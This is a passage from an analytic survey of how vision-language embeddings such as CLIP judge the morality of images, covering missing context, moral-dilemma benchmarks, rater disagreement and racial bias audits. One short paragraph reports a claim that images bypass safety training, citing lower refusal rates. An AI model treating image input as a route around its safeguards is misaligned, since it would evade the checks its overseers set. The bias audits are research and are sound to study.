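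An embedding model that processes the picture and the words together before producing a single vector could in principle represent how they interact. Developers still use Hateful Memes to test newer embedding models, including the one in *MMEmb-R1* (2026), which adds a reasoning step. A useful version of the test for moral judgement would pair each hateful meme with harmless ones that reuse its picture or its text, so that a classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising pictures of refugees or the word "rubbish".

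## Intention, consent and other facts a picture does not show

Suppose a photograph shows a man carrying a television out of a house. He has done nothing wrong if the television is his, but he may well be a burglar if it isn't, and the photograph doesn't show who owns it. This problem is different from the mistakes CLIP makes on some pictures when it misses a detail or mixes up who is doing what to whom.

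### What no encoder can recover

If a burglary and a house move produce exactly the same picture $x$, a classifier $f$ that receives only the picture must give the same answer, $f(x)$, in both cases. The correct answers differ, so it gets one wrong. This applies equally to a linear probe, a much larger network and a human viewer. Fine-tuning the encoder wouldn't help, because identical pictures would still have identical embeddings.

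Often a picture contains part of the evidence. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 photographs of men carrying televisions out of houses show burglaries. A forced door is visible in 60 of the burglaries and in none of the innocent photographs. The best accuracy that any judgement can reach from the picture alone is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\max\{p(\text{wrong}\mid x),\;1-p(\text{wrong}\mid x)\}$$

where $p(x)$ is the share of photographs that look like $x$. Every photograph with a forced door shows a burglary, and so do 40 of the other 940, or 4.3%. The best accuracy is therefore 0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 0.957, or 96%.

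If the encoder does not represent doors, a classifier does best by labelling every man innocent, which is right 90% of the time. A better encoder could prevent 60 of the classifier's 100 mistakes. The other 40 come from information that the picture does not show.

To tell the two causes apart, a researcher could show people the same photographs without context. If people can pick out the burglaries and a probe can't, the encoder or the probe is at fault. If people do no better than chance, the photographs probably lack the information.

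A classifier that lacks the deciding fact will use whatever correlates with that fact in the training data. For the man with the television, that could be a removal van, but it could also be his clothes or the colour of his skin.

### Facts that change the verdict

Ownership is only one of the facts that can reverse a verdict without changing the picture:

| What the picture shows | Missing fact | Innocent version | Wrongful version |
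|---|---|---|---|
| A man carries a television out of a house | Ownership | He is moving home | He is stealing it |
| A man cuts off a woman's long hair | Consent | She asked him to | He is punishing her |
| A nurse injects a patient | Belief | The nurse thinks the dose is correct | The nurse knows the dose is fatal |
| A woman smashes a car window | Reason | A dog is overheating inside | She wants the bag on the seat |
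| A car has just hit a cyclist | Intention | The driver skidded on ice | The driver aimed at the cyclist |

Psychologists have found that people rely heavily on such facts. According to the review *Moral judgment as information processing* (2015), people start from a negative event and someone's part in causing it. They also consider whether that person acted intentionally, what they wanted, and what they believed or could have foreseen. Eight-month-old babies already prefer someone who means to help over someone who means to harm, and children judge negligent harm worse than purely accidental harm.

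How much the missing facts matter depends on the judgement being made. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) reviews evidence that the weight people give to a wrongdoer's state of mind varies between judgements of wrongness, blame and punishment, and between kinds of moral content such as harm, purity and loyalty. Laws also differ, since some offences require a guilty mind and strict liability offences don't. A camera can record nearly everything that matters about a strict liability offence such as speeding, but much less of what matters about a murder.

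Kupfer et al. also propose that people look for information about intentions when it seems worth the effort. A person who sees someone carrying a neighbour's television out of the house can go over and ask about it, but a classifier that receives a single embedding can't gather more information.

### Why high scores on SMID don't settle the matter

SMID can't reveal this limit because its raters also saw only the photographs. If they assumed that a man with a television was moving home, their ratings reflect that assumption, whether or not it was true. A probe that predicts the ratings well has learned what people would guess from the picture. The R² ceiling of about 0.95 therefore applies to predicting people's impressions, and the ceiling for predicting what actually happened could be much lower.

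The benchmark from Jeong and colleagues has a related problem. They collected its pictures by searching for phrases such as "burglary" and "exam cheating" and removing irrelevant results by hand. The remaining pictures probably make the wrongdoing easy to see, for example by showing a balaclava and a crowbar. A photograph of a real burglar in ordinary clothes, taken from across the street, would be unlikely to appear in the results, or would look irrelevant if it did.

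An impression is clearly not enough to accuse someone of a crime, but it may be enough to document a dataset, because a picture that seems to show cruelty can upset people even if the actors were pretending.

### Do people see wrongdoing or infer it?

Psychologists disagree about how people get from a visible scene to a moral judgement. In 2018, De Freitas and Alvarez argued that vision supplies all the information people need to judge generic events. An earlier draft of *Moral dynamics* by Sosa, Ullman and colleagues groups De Freitas and Alvarez with researchers who connect moral judgement directly to visible features, such as the speed of a car when it hit a man.

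Research on what people perceive at a glance supports part of this view. A paper on "moral thin-slicing", excerpted on the blog Ethical Psychology (2023), reports that the visual system quickly extracts who has which role in an event and whether there is harm, and combines the two well enough to inform moral judgements. In *Automatic detection of moral information*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) recorded a brain signal that appears when the visual system automatically detects a change. Only immoral stimuli produced an early version of this signal, and its size didn't depend on whether the stimuli mattered for the viewer's task. The signal could still be a response to threat or unpleasantness rather than immorality, just as CLIP's results could reflect valence.

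In the published version of *Moral dynamics*, Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021) accept that people can judge visual scenes but doubt that features lead directly to the judgement. They propose that viewers first infer what the agent was thinking and what part the agent's action played in causing the outcome.

Sosa and colleagues model the first of these inferences with a simple equation. An agent's utility $U$ from taking action $a$ and ending up in state $s$ is the reward minus the cost:

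$$U(s,a)=R(s)-C(a)$$

Someone who uses 8 units of effort to push another person into a fire must value the result at more than 8 for the push to be worthwhile, whereas a push that takes 2 units requires a value only a little above 2. Effort therefore indicates how much the agent wanted the harm, and blame should rise with it. Only effort that contributes to the harm counts, so running in circles beforehand does not add blame.

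### The fireball experiments

To test the model, Sosa and colleagues made short videos of a blue agent, a green patient and a red fireball. The fireball burns the patient, who can't see it, but not the agent, who can. The agent might push the patient into the fireball in one video and fail to get out of the way in another.

The first experiment repeated a 2012 study by Iliev, Sachdeva and Medin, who had explained moral judgements by features such as distance, speed and contact. Forty-six people compared 11 pairs of videos and chose the one in each pair in which the agent behaved worse. According to the analysis published by CICL Stanford, a laboratory involved in the work, they picked the video in which the agent made more effort in 79% of their choices, and a majority did so in ten pairs. In the eleventh, only 26% did, close to the 25% in the original study, so that exception is probably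 real, and effort alone can't explain it.

In the second experiment, 83 people rated 17 videos, some for the agent's effort and others for how bad the agent's behaviour was. The third had 233 participants, 24 of whom failed an attention check. Each person rated 20 videos on one of four questions: effort, causal role, responsibility or badness. The researchers then compared statistical models of the moral ratings. One used effort and causal role, and another used eight visible features, including distance, duration, and whether the agent was moving.

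| | Badness, second experiment | Badness, third experiment | Responsibility, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with average ratings: effort only | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Correlation with average ratings: effort and causal role | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Correlation with average ratings: visible features | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Lead of the best inference model on held-out ratings | 5.5 ± 25.4 | 75.7 ± 13.7 | 45.6 ± 15.5 |

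The last row shows how much better effort, with or without causal role, predicted individual ratings than the other explanation did. The first number is the difference in log probability for ratings not used to fit the models, and the second is its standard error. The two explanations are practically tied in the second experiment, but effort predicted clearly better in the third.

Effort's lead over the visible features may be partly an artefact of how the models were set up. The effort models let the strength of the effect vary from person to person, while the features model let only the starting level vary. This favours effort when predicting individual ratings, and the features predicted average ratings at least as well. However, when the researchers fitted every model separately to each of the 52 people who rated badness, effort alone was the best model for 30 of them and the visible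 features for only 6. This comparison also disadvantages the features, because their model has to estimate nine numbers from each person's 20 ratings.

The effort values also came from people's judgements. Effort calculated from the simulated forces correlated with badness at only 0.72. So moral ratings closely follow how hard an agent seems to try, but the results don't show directly that viewers infer a desire to harm, because none of the four questions was about what the agent wanted. People may also judge effort largely from visible features, since in the third experiment their effort ratings correlated at 0.86 with whether the agent was moving.

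Lauer and colleagues pursued the feature-based side of this dispute with MoralNet, building on earlier work that predicted emotion ratings from image features alone. But a correct prediction fits both accounts, because a viewer who infers intentions must still infer them from something visible.

For frozen embeddings, the most important detail is the rule about who can see the fireball. The videos do not show this rule. If the agent couldn't see fireballs either, the same push would be an accident. Sosa and colleagues keep the rule fixed, so their videos contain most of the other information a viewer needs. Photographs rarely come with such rules, and they also lack motion, so a hard shove and a gentle nudge can look the same at the moment of contact.

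### When the setting changes the verdict

Sometimes the picture shows the deciding fact, and the difficulty is using it. Reading a book is normally fine, but not while driving. In *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2023) call a norm *defeasible* if context can overturn it. Their benchmark, NormLens, pairs a written action with a photograph of a setting. The model must classify the action as wrong, okay or impossible in that setting.

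The researchers gave ChatGPT 15,000 image descriptions. For each one, it suggested actions that would be acceptable in that setting and, for each action, another setting where it would be wrong. After filtering out unsuitable suggestions, the researchers searched for photographs that matched the settings where the actions would be wrong. Five people then judged each of about 2,200 combinations of a photograph and an action.

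The process used ChatGPT's ideas and was meant to produce only wrongful actions, but annotators judged more than 70% of the actions okay or impossible. They agreed unanimously on 934 combinations and split between two answers on 1,049. About 230 more received all three answers, and Han and colleagues left those out of the tests.

These are some of the scores on the unanimous combinations. The average gives each of the three answers equal weight:

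| Model | What it received | Wrong | Okay | Impossible | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4 | Action only | 30.5% | 97.4% | 1.8% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4 | Action and a machine-written description | 61.5% | 73.7% | 88.9% | 74.7% |
| BLIP-2 | Action and photograph | 18.7% | 99.4% | 1.3% | 39.8% |
| InstructBLIP | Action and photograph | 24.6% | 98.6% | 2.5% | 41.9% |
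| LLaVA | Action and photograph | 3.2% | 98.6% | 1.0% | 34.3% |

Models given the photograph itself called nearly every acceptable action okay, but also most of the others. They seem to have judged the action and mostly ignored the setting. Han and colleagues say that always answering "impossible" would score 42.5%, beating these models, but that figure is the unweighted share of combinations with that answer (397 of 934). The models' scores give each answer equal weight, and scored that way, always answering "impossible" would get 33.3%.

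GPT-4 scored 74.7% using only the written action and BLIP-2's descriptions of the photographs, while BLIP-2 itself scored 39.8%. BLIP-2 had therefore captured much of the relevant information in the photographs but could not use it to produce the right answer. Neither missing information nor a weak encoder can explain most of the failure here.

When ChatGPT received the accurate original image descriptions instead of BLIP-2's, it recognised more of the wrongful actions (80.2%, up from 71.1%) but did worse on the other two answers, and its average fell from 63.9% to about 60.7%. ChatGPT had helped to create the combinations, which may have given it an advantage on the wrongful ones.

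A linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings of the action and the setting would fail here for the same reason as with hateful memes, since reading and driving are each harmless alone. Han and colleagues didn't test frozen embeddings, and their scores are weak evidence of how generative models perform in 2026.

### Dilemmas as text, caption and picture

Generative vision-language models can accept, as text, facts that a picture leaves out. A user can give the model the picture of the man with the television and add that he lives there. The classifier is then $f(x,c)$, where $c$ is the added context, so the argument about identical pictures no longer applies. This helps only if the model uses the text properly when it also has a picture.

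Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 84,240 computer-generated dilemmas in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. A program sets how many people each choice would save or sacrifice, who they are, whether the harm is a means or a side effect, and whether the decision-maker benefits. It then writes a description and draws the scene in the style of a simple video game. This lets researchers change one fact at a time, which they can't do with earlier picture benchmarks such as M3oralBench, which uses AI-generated images.

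Each model faced the same dilemmas in three forms and could answer only yes or no:

- In text form, the model received a short written description.
- In caption form, it first described the picture and copied out the writing in it, then made its decision from its own words without the picture.
- In image form, it received the picture itself, with the dilemma written on it.

The caption form is there because a picture differs from a short text in two ways. It contains many extra details, and it requires visual processing. A caption adds the details but removes the visual input at the moment of decision. The total change therefore has two parts:

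$$\text{image}-\text{text}=(\text{caption}-\text{text})+(\text{image}-\text{caption})$$

Yang and colleagues attribute the first part to extra detail and the second to visual input.

### Fewer lives, same answer

The first experiment used 2,105 dilemmas in which acting would save some people and sacrifice others, in ratios from 1:10 to 10:1. Given the dilemmas as text, Llama 3.2 90B chose to act about 10% of the time when ten people would be sacrificed for every one saved, and 60% of the time when ten would be saved for every one sacrificed. Given them as images, it chose to act 30–35% of the time whatever the ratio.

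GPT-4o-mini and the smaller of two Qwen3-VL models also became less sensitive to the numbers. The larger Qwen3-VL model was more consistent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash remained about as sensitive with pictures as with text. For most models, results in caption form were close to those in text form, so extra detail alone doesn't seem to explain the change.

LLaVA almost never acted in text form and almost always did in image form, so Yang and colleagues present it as the most extreme case. But their analysis shows that it was hardly sensitive to the number of lives in any form. The picture changed its usual answer from no to yes, which could reflect a general tendency to agree when shown a picture.

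The second experiment, with 71,895 dilemmas, varied one other factor at a time. The table shows how much a factor changed the log odds of acting, where a negative number means that the model acted less often:

| Model | Factor | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | Harm is the means | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Harm is the means | Not significant | −0.02 | +0.15 |
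| LLaVA 1.6 34B | Decision-maker benefits | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |

A value of −0.42 multiplies the odds of acting by $e^{-0.42}$, or 0.66. If Llama would otherwise act half the time, it would act about 40% of the time when the harm was a means to an end. In image form, harm as a means would instead raise the rate slightly, from 50% to between 51% and 52%. The value changed by 0.18 between text and caption and by 0.30 between caption and image, for a total of 0.48. On Yang and colleagues' interpretation, extra detail therefore accounts for more than a third of the change.

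Gemini was again an exception, as its preference for choices that benefited the decision-maker hardly changed between forms. This preference was stronger than the other models' in every form.

### What the caption form leaves open

Some of the difference between the caption and image results may also come from writing the problem down first, regardless of any distraction from the picture. To make the caption, Yang and colleagues told each model to describe the dilemma, its consequences and the moral conflict, so the model had already spelled out the problem before it decided. In image form, it had to answer yes or no at once. Letting the model write the same description while keeping the picture in view would separate the effect of writing from the effect of the picture.

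Another useful control would be a picture of the written dilemma on a plain background. If the number of lives still did not affect the models' judgements, the problem would be reading the dilemma from pixels. If it did, the problem would be the drawn scene.

In the first experiment, every model copied out the writing with at least 95% similarity to the original, so misreading is not the main explanation there. In the third experiment, which combined many factors in 10,240 versions of the trolley problem, the similarity fell to 84% for Llama and 67% for GPT-4o-mini. Refusals to copy the text count as failures in these figures, so not every failure is a misreading.

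In that third experiment, Yang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of factor influenced the models' decisions. For the smaller Qwen model, the share due to characters' attributes, such as race, gender and profession, rose from 58% in caption form to 95% in image form. They conclude that pictures amplify demographic bias, but the share could rise without the attributes having any more influence. If their influence stayed at 58 and everything else fell from 42 to 3, their share would also be 58/61, or 95%. In the second experiment, preferences between groups of people mostly shrank towards zero in image form, which suggests the opposite of their conclusion.

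Yang and colleagues count the loss of those preferences as a failure. That makes sense for preferring people to animals, but is less obvious for preferring women to men or the poor to the rich, where treating everyone alike is defensible.

The researchers also suggest that pictures bypass safety training, which mostly uses text. As evidence, they report that Gemini refused fewer dilemmas when they were shown as images instead of text. Its refusal rate fell from 1.06% to 0.51% in the second experiment and from 0.55% to 0.06% in the third. But refusals were already rare with text, partly because the researchers had switched off the adjustable safety filters.

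These experiments test full vision-language models rather than frozen embeddings. LLaVA contains a CLIP image encoder and the Qwen models contain SigLIP 2, but a language model makes the decision, after training to follow instructions and, in most of the six models, training for safety. A linear probe on CLIP's embeddings has no such training to bypass. The result also differs from that on SMID, where image embeddings predicted moral ratings better than captions did. Yang and colleagues' dilemmas depend on numbers and intentions that words express exactly, while SMID's ratings depend on how a scene looks.

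Much stronger models have appeared since the six in this study. Gemini and the larger Qwen model were relatively stable, which suggests that newer models may be less easily distracted, but that needs testing.

The dilemmas also leave out the problem of the man with the television, because the text on each picture states every relevant fact. NormLens uses images closer to everyday photographs, but it doesn't allow the answer "it depends" either. A direct test would give a model the same photograph three times: once with a note that the man lives there, once with a note that the owners are away and don't know him, and once with no note. A good model should give different verdicts in the first two cases and, in the third, indicate that the verdict depends on whose television it is.

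## Whose judgements the embeddings reproduce

A moral classifier built on CLIP's embeddings reproduces the judgements of particular people. Web users wrote the captions that shaped the embeddings, raters supplied the labels for soft prompts and linear probes, and researchers chose the words for written labels. These people don't always agree, even when answering the same question about the same picture.

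### When raters disagree

Condez and colleagues asked twelve university students of various nationalities to label 200 images from their dataset, with three students per image. For each of the five moral foundations, the students chose virtue, vice or neutral, and were told to answer quickly from first impressions. The researchers later excluded one student whose answers hardly varied.

They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ between pairs of answers with the disagreement $D_e$ that would occur by chance:

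$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The table also shows how well their classifier agreed with the students' majority answer, on a similar scale (Cohen's kappa), and how many images had a consensus answer:

| Foundation | Agreement among students | Classifier's agreement with the majority | Images with a consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.417 | 0.451 | 85.1% |
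| Purity | 0.397 | 0.216 | 93.8% |
| Loyalty | 0.293 | 0.338 | 88.4% |
| Authority | 0.217 | 0.024 | 83.7% |
| Fairness | 0.184 | 0.233 | 94.6% |

Fairness has the lowest alpha but the most images with a consensus. This can happen when nearly all the answers are "neutral". Suppose 90% are neutral, 5% virtue and 5% vice. Two answers picked at random would differ 18.5% of the time. If two students looking at the same image differ 15% of the time, they agree on 85% of the images, but alpha is only 1 − 0.15/0.185, or 0.19. The students may have agreed that most pictures had nothing to do with fairness and disagreed about the few that might.

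The high rates of consensus that Condez and colleagues cite in support of their classifier are weak evidence, because three people choosing at random between three options would still produce a majority 78% of the time.

The classifier's agreement with the majority on authority was no better than chance, but it was right about authority for 84.7% of its SMID test photographs. Differences in labelling may explain the gap. SMID has only relevance ratings for authority, so Condez and colleagues used a photograph's overall moral rating to decide whether it showed good or bad authority. A photograph of a police officer comforting a lost child would count as virtuous authority, but a student might well choose virtue for care and neutral for authority. The pictures also differed, since most of the dataset came from ImageNet.

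Condez and colleagues suggest that people disagree more about fairness and authority because these concerns vary more between cultures. That may be true, but twelve students can't show it, because a disagreement between two students lowers alpha by the same amount whether they come from the same town or from different continents.

### What an average hides

Most training labels reduce all of a picture's ratings to one number. If half the raters give a photograph of a hunter with a dead deer a 1 for morality and the other half give it a 5, its average is 3, the same as for a photograph of a park bench that everyone rates 3. A regression trained on the averages has the same target for both pictures, so it can't learn that raters disagree about the hunter photograph.

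The average also depends on who is in the pool of raters. If a share $p$ of them belongs to a group whose average rating is $a$, and the rest belong to a group whose average is $b$, the label is

$$\bar y=pa+(1-p)b$$

Suppose the first group gives the hunter a 2 and the second gives him a 4. If 80% of the raters come from the first group, the average is 2.4, which makes the photograph "bad" by the usual rule for SMID. If only 20% do, the average is 3.6 and the label changes to "good", even though each group's ratings are the same as before.

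SMID's average ratings are highly reliable, so another sample of American crowd workers and Melbourne students would give nearly the same averages, but a sample from Lagos or Jakarta might not.

Condez and colleagues acknowledge that averaging erases cultural variation, and say that preserving it would require several, possibly conflicting, labels for each picture. SMID already allows a small version of this, because its raters include liberals and conservatives. A researcher could fit one probe to the liberals' averages and another to the conservatives'. If each group supplied a dozen ratings per photograph, and single ratings had a reliability of 0.40, the averages would have a reliability of 0.89, high enough to train on. The contested pictures would be those for which the two probes gave very different predictions.

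### Criminals and animals in a set of portraits

Captions raise a different problem, because they can associate a group of people with bad things regardless of what a picture shows. In the original CLIP paper, Radford and colleagues looked for such associations by having CLIP choose one of 21 labels for each of 10,000 portraits from FairFace, a collection of photographs balanced by age, gender and race. Fourteen labels combined a race with a gender, four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"), and three were related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). The portraits show people and no crimes, so every non-human or crime-related label is a mistake.

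| FairFace category | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP also gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. Young people fared worst, so Radford and colleagues repeated the test with "child" as an additional label. These are the shares of faces that got either a crime-related or a non-human label:

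| Age | Original labels | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3% | 2.3% |
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

Adding a label doesn't change any embeddings. If a toddler's portrait has a cosine of 0.21 with "suspicious person" and at most 0.20 with the labels for race and gender, CLIP picks "suspicious person". If someone adds a label with a cosine of 0.25, CLIP picks that label instead, but the portrait is still closer to "suspicious person" than to any of the race and gender labels. The person who writes the labels can therefore hide an association without removing it.

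The same competition between labels may explain why white faces got the most crime-related labels. People seldom mention in a caption that someone is white, so a label that includes the word is probably a poor match even for white faces. A label such as "thief" can then be the closest match with less similarity to the image. In another test on FairFace, CLIP recognised the race of white people with 58.3% accuracy using only written labels, compared with 91.3% for everyone else.

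Results also vary between versions of CLIP. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) follows the same procedure with ViT-B/16 and reports a non-human label for 0.2% of Black faces, down from 14.4%. The cause could be the encoder or small differences in label wording.

### Adjectives and occupations

In *Multimodal Bias*, Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023) tested CLIP with labels that nobody could assign correctly from a picture. They collected 1,260 pictures by searching Google Images for "man" and "woman" from nine regions of the world, using a common local language in each. They then used CLIP to find the best match for each picture among 308 English personality adjectives, and separately among 100 occupations.

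For the pictures of men found in Arabic, CLIP most often chose the adjectives "knowledgeable" (22 pictures) and "cowardly" (12). For the women, it most often chose "modest" (19) and "feminine" (18). A portrait doesn't show whether someone is a coward, so the choice can reflect only what CLIP associates with such faces, clothes and expressions. It may have chosen "modest" because of headscarves, which would mean it treated a style of dress as a moral trait.

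Across all regions, "beautician" and "housekeeper" made up 43% of the occupations CLIP chose for women. For men, the most common choice was "chief executive officer". Mandal and colleagues also measured how much closer each occupation's name was to words for men than to words for women in CLIP's text embeddings. This difference correlated at 0.68 with the occupation's median pay in the United States and at −0.78 with the share of women who work in it.

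CLIP's associations with occupations therefore partly match real differences in who does which job, but this doesn't make them safe to use in moral judgement. For example, men commit more crimes than women, but that is no evidence that the man in a particular portrait is a thief.

### From captions to associations

LAION's public collections offer a way to trace such associations back to the captions. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of almost 200 million people in that collection. They then selected the pictures whose captions contain one of 63 words related to crime, and calculated how each group's share of these pictures differs from its usual share:

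| Group | Change in share |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Men | +57% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

If its share rose by 206%, a group that appears in 2% of all pictures would appear in about 6% of those whose captions contain crime words. Such a caption can describe a victim, a witness or a lawyer as well as a criminal, so the rise doesn't mean that the captions call members of the group criminals. But contrastive training moves the picture's embedding towards that of the whole caption, whatever the person's role.

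The classifiers may have exaggerated some differences. Girrbach and colleagues trained the ethnicity classifier on pictures whose captions contained words linked to a region. If many such pictures from the Middle East show soldiers, the classifier could have learned to treat a uniform or a rifle as a sign that someone is Middle Eastern.

The team also tested how well this collection predicts the associations in CLIP models trained on it. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they counted how often pictures with that word in the caption showed women rather than men. They compared this with how much closer the word's embedding was to pictures of women than to pictures of men. A straight line explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the model's associations, depending on the test pictures. Counting which words occur with which people can thus predict much of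 a model's gender bias. The same analysis for ethnicity was inconclusive because too few captions connected the categories with people who weren't white.

### Do more data help?

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reliably weaken these associations. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested 14 OpenCLIP models on photographs of 597 people with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts. Each model chose between "human being" and the seven crime-related and non-human labels from the original audit. Larger models trained on 2 billion pairs were 65% more likely to label a Black man a criminal than those trained on 400 million, and 69% more likely to label a Latino man a criminal. Among the smaller models, the extra data lowered these probabilities by 20% for Black men and 47% for Latino men.

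These are relative changes, so a rise of 65% could be from 2% to 3.3% or from 40% to 66%. The labels probably also inflate the absolute rates, because the only harmless option was "a photo of a human being", which people rarely write under a portrait.

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, found a similar pattern on FairFace. They measured the relative gap between two groups. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminal, the gap is 0.5. With more LAION data, the average racial gap in crime-related labels grew from 2.76 to 4.02 for a large OpenCLIP model and shrank from 1.64 to 1.30 for a small one. On another set of photographs, of people in scenes such as offices and laboratories, the gap grew for both models.

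Their comparison between OpenAI's data and LAION's is harder to interpret. They conclude that LAION's data improve gender fairness and increase racial skew, but their own figures for crime-related labels mostly show the opposite. At equal model and data size, the gender gap was larger with LAION's data in three of four comparisons, and the racial gap was smaller in three of four.

### How a moral classifier can inherit an association

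Suppose that two photographs show the same handshake, except that one of the men is white in the first and Middle Eastern in the second. Let $d$ be the resulting difference between the two embeddings. A linear classifier with weights $w$ then gives the second photograph a score that differs by

$$w\cdot d$$

Suppose a classifier flags a picture as negative if its score is above 0.014, and $w\cdot d$ is 0.004. A handshake that scores 0.012 with the white man scores 0.016 with the Middle Eastern man, so the classifier flags only the second picture. A picnic at 0.007 stays below the cut-off and a man kicking a dog at 0.021 stays above it, whoever is in the picture. The association changes the classification of borderline pictures only, so it may hardly change overall accuracy even if one group gets most of the false alarms.

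With written labels, $w$ is the embedding of the negative sentence minus that of the positive one, so the association comes from the captions. Girrbach and colleagues found that 40% of the non-neutral captions for pictures of Middle Eastern people had negative sentiment, the highest share of any ethnic group.

With a linear probe, $w$ also depends on the training photographs and the people who rated them. If most of the training photographs of Middle Eastern people show wars, the probe can reduce its error by giving weight to the people's appearance, even if the raters judged every picture fairly. A probe can easily use information about race, since a linear classifier that Radford and colleagues fitted to CLIP's embeddings of FairFace portraits identified people's race with about 93% accuracy.

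Removing an association without side effects is difficult. Al Sahili and colleagues tested a method called Bias Prompts, which strips text embeddings of the directions that correspond to words for gender and race. For the smaller of OpenAI's two models, the gender gap in crime-related labels on FairFace fell from 1.19 to 0.11. But the racial gap rose from 1.81 to 2.95, and the share of all portraits that got a crime-related label rose from 8% to 28%, so the gender gap alone was not enough to judge the method.

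All these audits used labels such as "criminal" rather than Q16 or a probe trained on SMID, so they don't show how large $w\cdot d$ is for those classifiers. Comparing the classifiers' scores on pictures that are identical except for the apparent ethnicity of the people in them would measure it directly.

### Moral scores for news photographs

Zhu and colleagues applied their regression to photographs from *New York Times* articles published between January 2010 and June 2018. They used the version that adds a photograph's embedding to its caption's embedding, and trained it on all of SMID. Photographs from the sections on New York and the United States scored higher on average for morality than those from the sections on Europe, Asia, Africa and the Middle East. Photographs from the sections on Africa and the Middle East scored highest for relevance to care and purity.

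The differences between subjects were small. On the scale from 1 to 5, health had the highest average at 3.28, followed by sports at 3.12, while business, science and technology were all close to 3.09. Sports scored highest for fairness, apparently because many of the pictures show referees. The model reacts to what people in SMID's photographs look like, and a referee can also appear in a picture of a very unfair match.

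Zhu and colleagues describe the regional differences as implicit bias in the news. But nobody rated these photographs, so the differences could also come from the model. If $\hat y$ is a predicted rating, $y$ the rating that people would have given, and $e$ the prediction error $\hat y-y$, the gap between the averages for regions A and B is

$$\bar{\hat y}_A-\bar{\hat y}_B=(\bar y_A-\bar y_B)+(\bar e_A-\bar e_B)$$

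A predicted gap of 0.2 could mean that people would rate the photographs from B 0.2 points lower. It could equally mean that people would rate both sets the same and the model underrates those from B. Averaging over thousands of photographs cancels random errors but not errors in the same direction, so the small standard errors don't rule out either explanation.

Much of the gap probably reflects what the photographs show. Zhu and colleagues report that most of the photographs from Africa and the Middle East show warfare and its aftermath, with captions such as "Rebels with the body of the commander". Local pages, by contrast, also cover restaurants, schools and theatre. The low scores for Europe support this explanation too, because a foreign desk that mainly covers conflict and disaster would account for them, while prejudice against Middle Eastern or African faces would not easily do so.

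Even a real gap could have causes other than bias in the choice of photographs. Foreign pages might contain more violent pictures because there was more violence to report, because editors skipped peaceful stories, or because they chose the most violent picture for each story. Comparing the published photographs with others that news agencies offered from the same place and day would help separate these explanations.

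The model could still have added to the gap. It learned from short machine-written captions, whereas journalists write the newspaper's captions and often name people and places. If CLIP's embedding of "Baghdad" is close to captions about bombings, a photograph of a quiet market there could score lower than one of the same market in Boston. Replacing the place names in the captions, or using the images alone, would be an easy check. Having people from several countries rate a few hundred photographs from each region would be a better one. Until someone does this, the scores are best read as a rough guide to what the photographs show rather than a measure of the newspaper's morals.

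### Culture and language

English dominates the data behind these models. The search queries used to collect CLIP's training data came from the English Wikipedia, and many later datasets keep only pairs with English captions. Al Sahili and colleagues cite Pouget and colleagues (2024), who link this filtering to cultural and socioeconomic blind spots.

Filtering by language changes both which pictures remain and who describes them. If a collection drops every caption in Swahili, it loses many of the wedding and school photographs that Kenyans and Tanzanians share with one another. A larger share of the remaining pictures then comes from tourists, charities and international news agencies, who photograph and mention different things.

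LAION-400M shows signs of this imbalance. Girrbach and colleagues' classifier labelled about 28% of the people in it as white, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, and couldn't determine ethnicity for more than half. They also found that the topics most strongly associated with white women included pregnancy and flowers, those for white men included health and ageing, and those for Middle Eastern men included Islam, weapons and the military. Having children and growing old are especially associated with white people in this collection, although people of every ethnicity do both.

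Written labels also reflect the language of whoever chose them. Translating "This image is about something negative" into Hindi for a multilingual model would not guarantee an Indian judgement, because the model might have learned to place the Hindi sentence close to the English one. If the two sentences produced different verdicts, the cause could be a difference in norms or less Hindi in the training data.

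Recruiting new raters is easier than collecting new captions. A researcher in India could collect about 30 moral ratings for each of SMID's 2,941 photographs, some 88,000 in total, and fit a new probe to the same frozen embeddings. This could work well for a norm about eating beef, since English captions often name the food and training on them favours embeddings that represent it. It would probably work less well for a norm against handing someone food with the left hand, because English captions rarely mention which hand a person uses and the embeddings may not represent it.
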